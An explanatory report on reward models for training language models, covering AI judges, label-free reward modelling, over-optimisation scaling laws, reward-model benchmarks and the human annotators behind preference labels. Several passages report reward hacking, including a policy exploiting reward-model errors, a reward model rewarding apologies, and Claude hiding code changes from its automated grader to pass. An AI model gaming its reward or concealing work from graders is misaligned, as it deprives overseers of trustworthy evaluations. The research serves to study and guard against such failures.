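A developer can also skip the reward model and have an AI judge score every answer as the policy writes it. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. The judge rates one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If it gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the reward is 7.1.

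People preferred summaries from a policy trained this way to summaries from one trained with a reward model in 60% of comparisons. In both cases the AI judge was the same size as the policy. The reward model may have lost some of the judge's knowledge in learning to imitate it. It was also trained on a fixed set of answers, and the policy's answers could become different from these as it trained. The judge did not depend on such a set. But it can still be wrong about new kinds of answers, and its mistakes then directly affect the policy's reward.

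Direct judging takes more compute if the judge is large or reasons at length. In one experiment, *Reward Reasoning Model* used a 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and the judge compared each answer with four of the others. Elo ratings computed from these comparisons served as the rewards. The policy's accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning rose steadily, even though the training questions had no reference answers.

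That design needs 32 comparisons for eight answers, or four per answer. If a judgement is as long as an answer, judging the answers takes about 18 times as much compute as writing them (4 × 32 / 7). At the other extreme, InstructGPT's small reward model read each answer once, which took about 3% of the compute that the largest policy used to write it.

None of these projects varied the share of compute used for judging while holding the total fixed, so they don't show how best to divide it. The last few hundred comparisons brought only small gains, which suggests that a developer should at least test whether the same compute would help more if it were used to train the policy on more prompts.

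### Reward models without preference labels

Developers can also use compute to train reward models on unlabelled data. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) began with a million labelled pairs and added three batches of 500,000 unlabelled ones. For each batch, their reward model chose the winner of each pair and a second model explained each choice. They then trained the reward model on its own choices and those explanations.

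A model that learns from its own choices can reinforce its mistakes. The researchers therefore took a majority vote over several runs and discarded low-confidence choices and incorrectly formatted explanations. These filters remove unstable choices but keep mistakes the model makes confidently every time. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.9 points higher on RM-Bench than a basic generative reward model. That comparison includes the benefit of written reasoning, so it does not show how much the unlabelled pairs added.

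Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no preference labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They cut passages of mathematical web text in two and trained a reward model to score each passage's real continuation above those of other passages. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons, which go into the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

Training on 11 million tokens raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, including gains on safety questions. The gain was only 0.8 points when the researchers cut the text only between sentences. They believe this left each batch with passages from unrelated pages, so the wrong continuations were too easy to reject.

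They also used a 7-billion-parameter version to train policies. It raised a small Llama policy's accuracy on a mathematics test from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as a Skywork reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs. However, a control whose scoring layer still had its random starting values raised accuracy to 39.9%, so only about 2 of the 15 points can be credited to what the reward model learned from the web text.

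Process reward models score each step of a solution. Labels for them are especially expensive because an expert has to check every step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) instead inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and measured the probability that a language model assigned to each sign.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a plus sign after steps one, two and three. The probability that the first mistake is in step three is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50, and the probability that there is no mistake is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.22. The researchers had the model assess several solutions together, because this made its judgements more reliable, and trained a reward model to reproduce the results.

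Using this reward model to pick the best of eight solutions gave 60.1% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for one trained on human step labels. Training took 5.5 hours on eight chips instead of 4.25. At $3 per chip-hour, the extra compute would cost $30, far less than having experts check hundreds of thousands of steps.

The reward model trained without labels also worked better in reinforcement learning. The policy Qwen2.5-Math-7B exploited the human-label reward model's errors so quickly that training collapsed within 50 iterations. With the label-free reward model, it finished training and scored 82.9% on a standard test, compared with 80.1% when the reward came from checking final answers. A different policy eventually exploited both reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference, but it shows that training a reward model on human labels does not guarantee that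 its errors will be harder to exploit.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to images. The researchers took captions from the web and changed one detail in each, for example turning a red fence into a blue one. They trained a small scoring layer on top of an unchanged vision-language model to prefer the original caption. A single processor core made 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds. With a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model, the reward model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark and roughly matched it on two others.

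The choice of edits had an effect that the benchmark did not show. The researchers trained two scoring layers on separate halves of the edits, divided by whether another model could detect the change. The layers scored about the same on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting captions that described things not in the image.

They then retrained the scoring layer on the policy's own captions, with automatic checks supplying the labels. Using the retrained layer to choose captions cut made-up objects by 5.1 points compared with the original policy, even though the layer's scores on the reward benchmarks went down. This supports the condition that a reward model has to be accurate on the answers the policy writes now, which a general benchmark cannot test.

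These methods still depend on people. The Qwen models behind several of them had already been instruction-tuned, and people wrote the web text and captions. Researchers also decided what counted as worse, such as a mismatched continuation or a wrong colour. The methods' results are strongest where mistakes are factual, and they offer little evidence about tone, tact or other qualities on which people disagree.

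### Tasks that few people can judge

The compute argument matters most for work that only a few experts can assess. Ye and Benton use the term "fuzzy" for tasks that are hard to verify, such as diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI alignment research. They studied cases where experts can still judge the work but do not have time to judge much of it.

Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. Stronger Claude models served as the expert, writing a detailed review of each piece and scoring it out of 100. Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated this as the most a policy could gain, and tested how much of it they could get with fewer reviews.

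Their reward model was a copy of the policy's starting model, used as a judge. They trained the policy against it, collected expert reviews of the policy's latest outputs, updated the reward model, and then continued training.

| How the reward model used the expert's reviews | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, except to decide when to stop | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
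| Through a rubric based on the reviews | 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning, with fewer reviews | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Through fine-tuning, with more reviews | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubric method used about 3,000 reviews for the stories. At $25 each, these would cost $75,000, while 50 times as many would cost $3.75 million, though an expert would probably take longer to write a detailed review than to make a comparison. For the research plans, the rubric was no better than the judge's original prompt. Changing the reward model's parameters worked much better than changing its instructions.

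The expert's written comments were more useful than the scores. A reward model trained only on the scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with as many reviews as the largest fine-tuning run. One trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. An expert with little time may therefore help more by explaining a few judgements than by giving many ratings. The evidence covers two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and Claude models stood in for human experts, who may be less consistent.

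Recovering 100% of the gain means only that the policy did as well as it would have if the expert had reviewed everything. The expert was also much more capable than the policy. The experiments therefore show that compute can make up for limited expert review, but they do not test whether it can help where the expert cannot judge the output.

More compute can make a policy better than its annotators in some respects. A reward model averages out annotators' random mistakes, and people can recognise better work than they can produce. A judge model that solves the problem itself or runs the code also has evidence that a hurried annotator lacked.

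None of this corrects a mistake that the annotators share, and every additional score will push the policy further towards it. Longer reasoning does not reliably correct it either, because the training of DeepSeek-GRM and the two reasoning judges rewarded reasoning that reached the same verdict as the labels, even where the labels were wrong.

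## How good must a reward model be, and how is that tested?

A reward model has to be accurate enough for the amount of optimisation a developer plans to apply to it. Picking the best of ten answers demands much less accuracy than a long reinforcement learning run, in which the policy keeps finding answers that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a policy could raise its score by apologising.

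This kind of over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### How quality rises and then falls

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's answers at many points in training. Collecting that many human judgements is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the labels. As they optimised a policy against each small reward model, they tracked the policy's gold score.

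They did this with best-of-N sampling and with reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, while the small reward model's own score kept going up. Two formulas fit the gold curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

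The gold score is measured in standard deviations above the starting policy's average. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-N, quality peaks at d = 2, where it is one standard deviation above its starting level. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching this peak takes about 150 answers per prompt. With a better reward model, whose β is 0.2, quality would peak at 1.25 standard deviations above the start, with about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

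Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of reward model, and β fell smoothly as size increased. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, but going through the same labels four times made no difference.

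A larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

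They attribute the curve to two kinds of error in the reward model. One is random noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise that happens to raise the score. If the variance of true quality is three times that of the noise, three quarters of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality and the rest is noise. Under simple assumptions about the noise, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score.

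The fall probably happens because the policy writes answers unlike any in the training data. If the longer answer was always better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that score highly but are too long.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

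### What more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. They show that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. K is the KL budget, meaning how far the policy may move from its start, and M is the number of comparisons. Their exact upper limit is

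gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. p represents how much the labels on one prompt help with another. In this model, quality follows a bell curve, and each answer's quality is independent of the others'.

The proof combines two separate limits. The first comes from the KL budget. A starting policy whose probabilities are unrelated to quality gives answers of average quality. Raising that average by t standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least t²/2 from the starting policy, so a budget of K allows an improvement of at most √(2K) standard deviations.

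The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. Even a perfect reading of the labels can only identify the best of those 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare each with all the others, so M = 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 answers completely. The policy then picks the best relevant answer that its KL budget allows. For large budgets, this comes within a factor of √2 of the upper limit, and the growth rate is the same when the labels are noisy.

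Because of the logarithm, extra labels raise the upper limit by less and less. If labels transfer fully between prompts (p = 1) and the KL budget is not the constraint, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.77 to 5.16 standard deviations, or about 37%. Doubling the 300,000 raises it another 2.6% and would cost $201,000 at the $0.67 per comparison that Lee and colleagues estimated.

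Adding labels helps more where labels transfer poorly. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons nearly triples the limit. A developer with plenty of general chat data may therefore gain more from labels in a subject with little data than from more chat labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data contained 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. They started with two prompts (600 comparisons) and added more until they had used all 300,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached with any number of answers.

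For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, while a curve based on √M explained 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%. For the two larger reward models, trained on noise-free labels, the √(ln M) curve fitted significantly better than all three alternatives. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

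There is strong evidence for sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Every increase in the number of comparisons also added new prompts, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer collects more labels on the same prompts. The researchers only selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

The theory also treats each answer's quality as independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about a similar one, whereas a real reward model generalises from the answers it has seen. And it assumes the pairs are fixed before anyone knows which answers are good, so the formula does not cover labels collected on a policy's latest answers.

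Neither study can detect errors in its gold model. If a gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to ramble counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues mention that labels can also differ from what people want, for example when a labeller chooses an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Real over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than in these curves. The small reward models may also share some of the large one's mistakes, which would make them look more reliable than they would if tested against human preferences.

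### What benchmarks predict

Real policies have no gold score to look up. The direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge its outputs. This is slow and expensive, so developers usually start with a benchmark.

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a better and a worse answer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that benchmarks of this kind often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style.

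RM-Bench removes that shortcut by taking nearly all its answers, right and wrong, from the same model, GPT-4o. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

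Each answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This let Liu and colleagues measure how style affects a reward model's accuracy. The best model they tested was right on 89.0% of pairs when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 74.7% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, the model was right on only 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

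*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part has 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each answered 32 times by the same model, so the wrong answers are mistakes a model made naturally.

RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is the newest of the four. A reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Some prompts instead have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. Leading reward models score about 20 points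 lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

The papers on the last three benchmarks also report how well scores predict results, using a correlation where 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 would be none.

| Benchmark | Reward models compared | Use of the reward model | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 4 | Training with PPO | 0.21 |
| RM-Bench | 4 | Training with PPO | 0.55 |
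| RewardBench | 9 | Labelling pairs for DPO | Negative |
| PPE | 9 | Labelling pairs for DPO | 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Choosing the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
| RewardBench 2 | 17 | Training with PPO | Rough signal for weak reward models only |

These figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks. With only four reward models, neither 0.21 nor 0.55 is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, whereas Frick and colleagues deliberately chose nine strong models that would be hard to tell apart.

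PPE has the most realistic test of training results. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of the nine reward models scored them all. The researchers used each model's scores to build a set of preference pairs, trained a copy of Llama on each set, and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes. The best copy had a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error, so a reward model's strong benchmark record did not guarantee that training with it would improve Llama.

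Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall barely predicted them. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category also tended to predict the ratings better than its average accuracy did, and Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. But the benchmark votes and the votes on the trained models came from users of the same website, so the correlation may be lower for other audiences.

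Malik and colleagues found that reward models with higher benchmark scores usually gave better results when used to choose the best of 16 answers. In PPO training, however, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality.

Some of the top scorers did much worse than that, because they came from a different lineage than the policy. The policy in these experiments was Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI had built from Meta's base Llama model. A reward model built from Meta's chat version of the same Llama often failed to improve the policy. Results also dropped when a reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model.

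### Why accuracy is not enough

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for part of this. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because the policy learns from the differences between them.

In the previous section's example, a reward model gave scores of 8, 5, 6 and 5 to four answers that an expert had scored 70, 60, 50 and 40. Its ranking was partly wrong, but the estimated push towards better answers was 40. A second reward model ranks all four answers correctly but scores them 6.03, 6.01, 5.99 and 5.97. Its advantages are only 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, so the same calculation gives a push of 1, and the policy improves one fortieth as much per step despite the perfect ranking.

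Multiplying all its scores by a constant would help in this example, but not in general. A reward model may spread its scores widely across answers that the policy almost never writes and barely separate the ones it usually writes. Razin and colleagues measure the useful spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the current policy. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, that minimum time is ten times longer.

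They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and quick with an almost entirely inaccurate one. If the inaccurate model gives a very high score to one excellent answer, it can rank all the others backwards. Because the variance depends on the policy's answers, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

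To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They used another reward model's scores as the gold standard, and built a sixth model by shrinking the gaps between those scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
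|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial sixth model. Accuracy still mattered, since an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

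For the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models was a better training signal than the gold scores. But with longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the trained reward models, and could fall. High variance therefore speeds up learning of whatever the reward model rewards. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the gold score by as much.

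An ordinary benchmark would have ranked the wrong reward model higher here. The reward model trained on none of the policy's answers was 13 points more accurate on other models' answers than the one trained only on the policy's answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits the finding that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. Reward variance might also help explain why Lee and colleagues got a better policy from a less accurate reward model, though they did not measure it. It could also partly explain why Gadetsky and colleagues found that two reward models were equally good at choosing answers but gave very different results in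 reinforcement learning.

### Safeguards during training

The most direct safeguard is to label the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting a run of length d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × ln k. With β at 0.1 and d at 5, four rounds would add about 0.7 standard deviations. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

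*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds with a simulated gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, but it limited how much the policy could gain. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) provides some evidence from real annotators. It reports that Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week on new human feedback, and that crowd workers rated the resulting models substantially higher.

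Reusing old labels is cheaper than collecting new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to answer pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. With no additional data, policies trained this way kept improving after those trained with standard PPO had stopped. The study also shows that standard RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited labels, if the labels are all for the starting policy's answers. Reweighting can help only while the old data contains answers similar to the current policy's.

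**Ensembles.** A developer can train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on, for example by using the lowest score as the reward. An answer scored 9, 8 and 2 would then lose to one scored 6, 6 and 5, despite its higher average. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists ensembles as a practical direction. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others, which found, in the words of its title, that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Like a panel of AI judges, an ensemble misses errors that its members share, and reward models trained on the same labels from the same base model are likely to share many.

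In Gao's experiments, the usual KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings. The right KL limit is also hard to choose, because Aouad's theory suggests one that grows with ln(pM), but nobody knows p for a real dataset. KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk, since a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal, while a large one may be harmless.

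The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished system with human judgements that were not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. The reasoning is sound, because the reward score can keep rising after quality peaks. But there is little direct evidence of how well this works as a safeguard. Checking can limit the damage from a poor reward model, but it does not improve the model. When Ye and Benton used expert reviews only to decide when to stop training, their policies achieved less than half of the possible gain.

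The checks also need new labels each time the policy changes, because people have to judge its new answers. Suppose the policy's win rate against a fixed rival falls from 60% to 57% between two checkpoints. With 400 judgements at each, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, so the fall couldn't be distinguished from noise. Detecting it with reasonable confidence would take more than 2,000 judgements per checkpoint. More judgements will not help if the people checking share the annotators' tastes, as OpenAI found when users in its A/B tests preferred the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

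## Which labels do developers use today, and what is left to people?

Developers still pay thousands of people to rate answers and write training material, and they combine this work with AI-generated data and automatic grading. Anthropic and OpenAI publish little about how much of a model's reward comes from each source.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The official template has sections for public datasets, privately obtained data, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. It has no section for preference labels, so a company can complete it without saying who or what made the labels.

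Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training material, but does not identify the judges. According to the *System Card* (2026) for the same model, Anthropic uses crowd workers, engaged through data platforms, to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The card's section on these workers gives no figures for their number or pay.

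Anthropic may also train on chats that users rated with the thumbs buttons, and on data from its employees' use of unreleased models. It is unclear from the summary whether a thumbs-up counts as a reward, as it did in the GPT-4o update, or only makes a chat available for training.

Some of the reward comes from automatic checks. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude sometimes hid code changes from the automated system grading its work in order to pass. When the company later gave its models records of these sessions and asked them to summarise the work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. Developers therefore still have to find out how a model is passing its automatic checks.

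OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialised models. OpenAI and its vendors also created data, some of it with experienced professionals. The summary does not mention preference labels.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a large set of examples to teach the model the company's Model Spec, a written set of principles for how its models should behave. OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training. The card's section on data and training says the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning but does not identify who or what assigned the rewards.

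AI models probably supplied some of the preference labels used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. "Supervising" could mean scoring answers, watching the training run for problems, or both.

### Google, Meta and open-weight developers

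Workers have described some of the human labelling behind Google's and Meta's products. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reposts a Guardian investigation of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI output for Google. GlobalLogic began in 2023 with 25 "super raters" and expanded the team to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. Many had been teachers, and others were writers or had doctorates in subjects such as physics. A journalist in California told Nieman Lab that she works through a platform called Outlier, rating anonymised conversations from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT against a rubric. These accounts show that people rate the answers, but not how Google or Meta uses the ratings in training.

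Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have published research on several kinds of label. Nvidia released the human comparisons in HelpSteer3. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team turned forum votes into preference labels for WorldPM, and DeepSeek trained its generative reward model on existing preference data. Readers cannot tell from such papers which labels went into a particular release, such as DeepSeek-V4.

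The EU summaries vary in quality. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 80 of them and has graded most for transparency and usefulness. In its *GPAI Training Transparency*, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family received a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 and Meta's Muse Spark a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both. The best grades went to smaller developers, including the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The grades cover all training data, so a high grade does not mean that a developer has explained its preference labels.

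### Rating ChatGPT's conversations

Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies. A contractor chooses a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of replies.

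Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* describes how contractors on the project score replies. They compare four replies and score each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). They must identify at least three points on which the replies meet or miss the expected behaviour, and justify their choice in writing. If all four scores differ, they give a preference label for each of the six possible pairs, so OpenAI could train on those labels or on the scores themselves.

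OpenAI's instructions call for replies that are accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Contractors also mark down flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. OpenAI is paying people to discourage the sycophancy that users' ratings had helped encourage in GPT-4o. In Coyne's terms, the contractors mainly extend the company's judgement, because they apply its standard instead of their own taste.

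That standard changes. In Báo Gia Lai's Vietnamese report *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, one worker said that OpenAI often updated the guidelines and that some requirements were hard to reconcile. If so, two contractors who each followed the guidelines perfectly may still produce conflicting labels months apart because the guidelines changed.

The conversations can also contain private details. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal information but acknowledges that the filter misses some. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

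### Keeping AI out of human labels

The contractors are not supposed to use AI, but some do. For a second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three people working on OpenAI projects. Two said that contractors had been dismissed for using AI, and one said that colleagues used it "all the time". A former contractor admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

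Other contractors review the work and look for signs of AI, such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. They aren't allowed to use detection software, because OpenAI's project documents describe it as unreliable, or to tell a suspected rater which signs they noticed. They also can't use AI themselves, even to check grammar or translate. Reviewers who rely on these signs will catch a rater who copies carelessly more easily than one who asks a chatbot for a verdict and rewrites its reasons. The number of dismissals is therefore a poor measure of how many labels came from AI.

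The ban keeps human labels more independent of AI judges, which matters if OpenAI uses those labels to check the judges. It may also make some labels worse, since the Skywork project got its most useful human labels from annotators who had AI tools.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. One such person would have little effect on a large dataset. If 80% of honest raters prefer answer A, and 1% of all labels come from people who reverse their real preference, A wins 79.4% of the labels instead of 80%. The damage would be greater in a specialised subject where only a few people supply the labels.

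### Numbers and pay

Pay varies widely, even for similar work:

| Work | Reported number of people | Reported hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist rating for Google at GlobalLogic | | From $16 |
| "Super rating" for Google at GlobalLogic | Almost 2,000 | From $21 |
| Rating chatbot conversations through Outlier | | $17–20 on most projects (one worker) |
| Rating ChatGPT conversations in Project Lily | Hundreds | Over $50 (one worker) |
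| Creating simulated work tasks for OpenAI in Project Stagecraft | 3,000–4,000 | At least $50 |

The last row comes from Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, a summary of a news report. The project's recruiter, Handshake, advertises up to $500 an hour for experts. This maximum does not indicate what a typical expert earns.

Unpaid time can lower a worker's real hourly rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a UK worker who started at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which lowers his average to $11.25. A television writer's essay in Askhoma's *I Work in Hollywood* describes 20 unpaid hours of tests before being hired at $52 an hour. These are individual cases, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters.

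The figures give only a rough idea of spending. Stagecraft's 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers together earn at least $1.5 million to $2 million for every ten hours each of them works, not including Handshake's fee. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's EU summary gives a total for human data.

### Has compute replaced people?

Google's team of super raters grew about eightyfold, which suggests that compute has not simply replaced annotators. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022, and its projects later had a workforce of more than 10,000, according to one of the internal documents that Cox obtained. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one covers various projects and includes people who review other contractors' work.

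Even a workforce of that size could not label comparisons as fast as reinforcement learning uses them. If 10,000 people each worked 20 hours a week, they would need more than six weeks to make the five million expert comparisons in the earlier cost estimate for one long training run.

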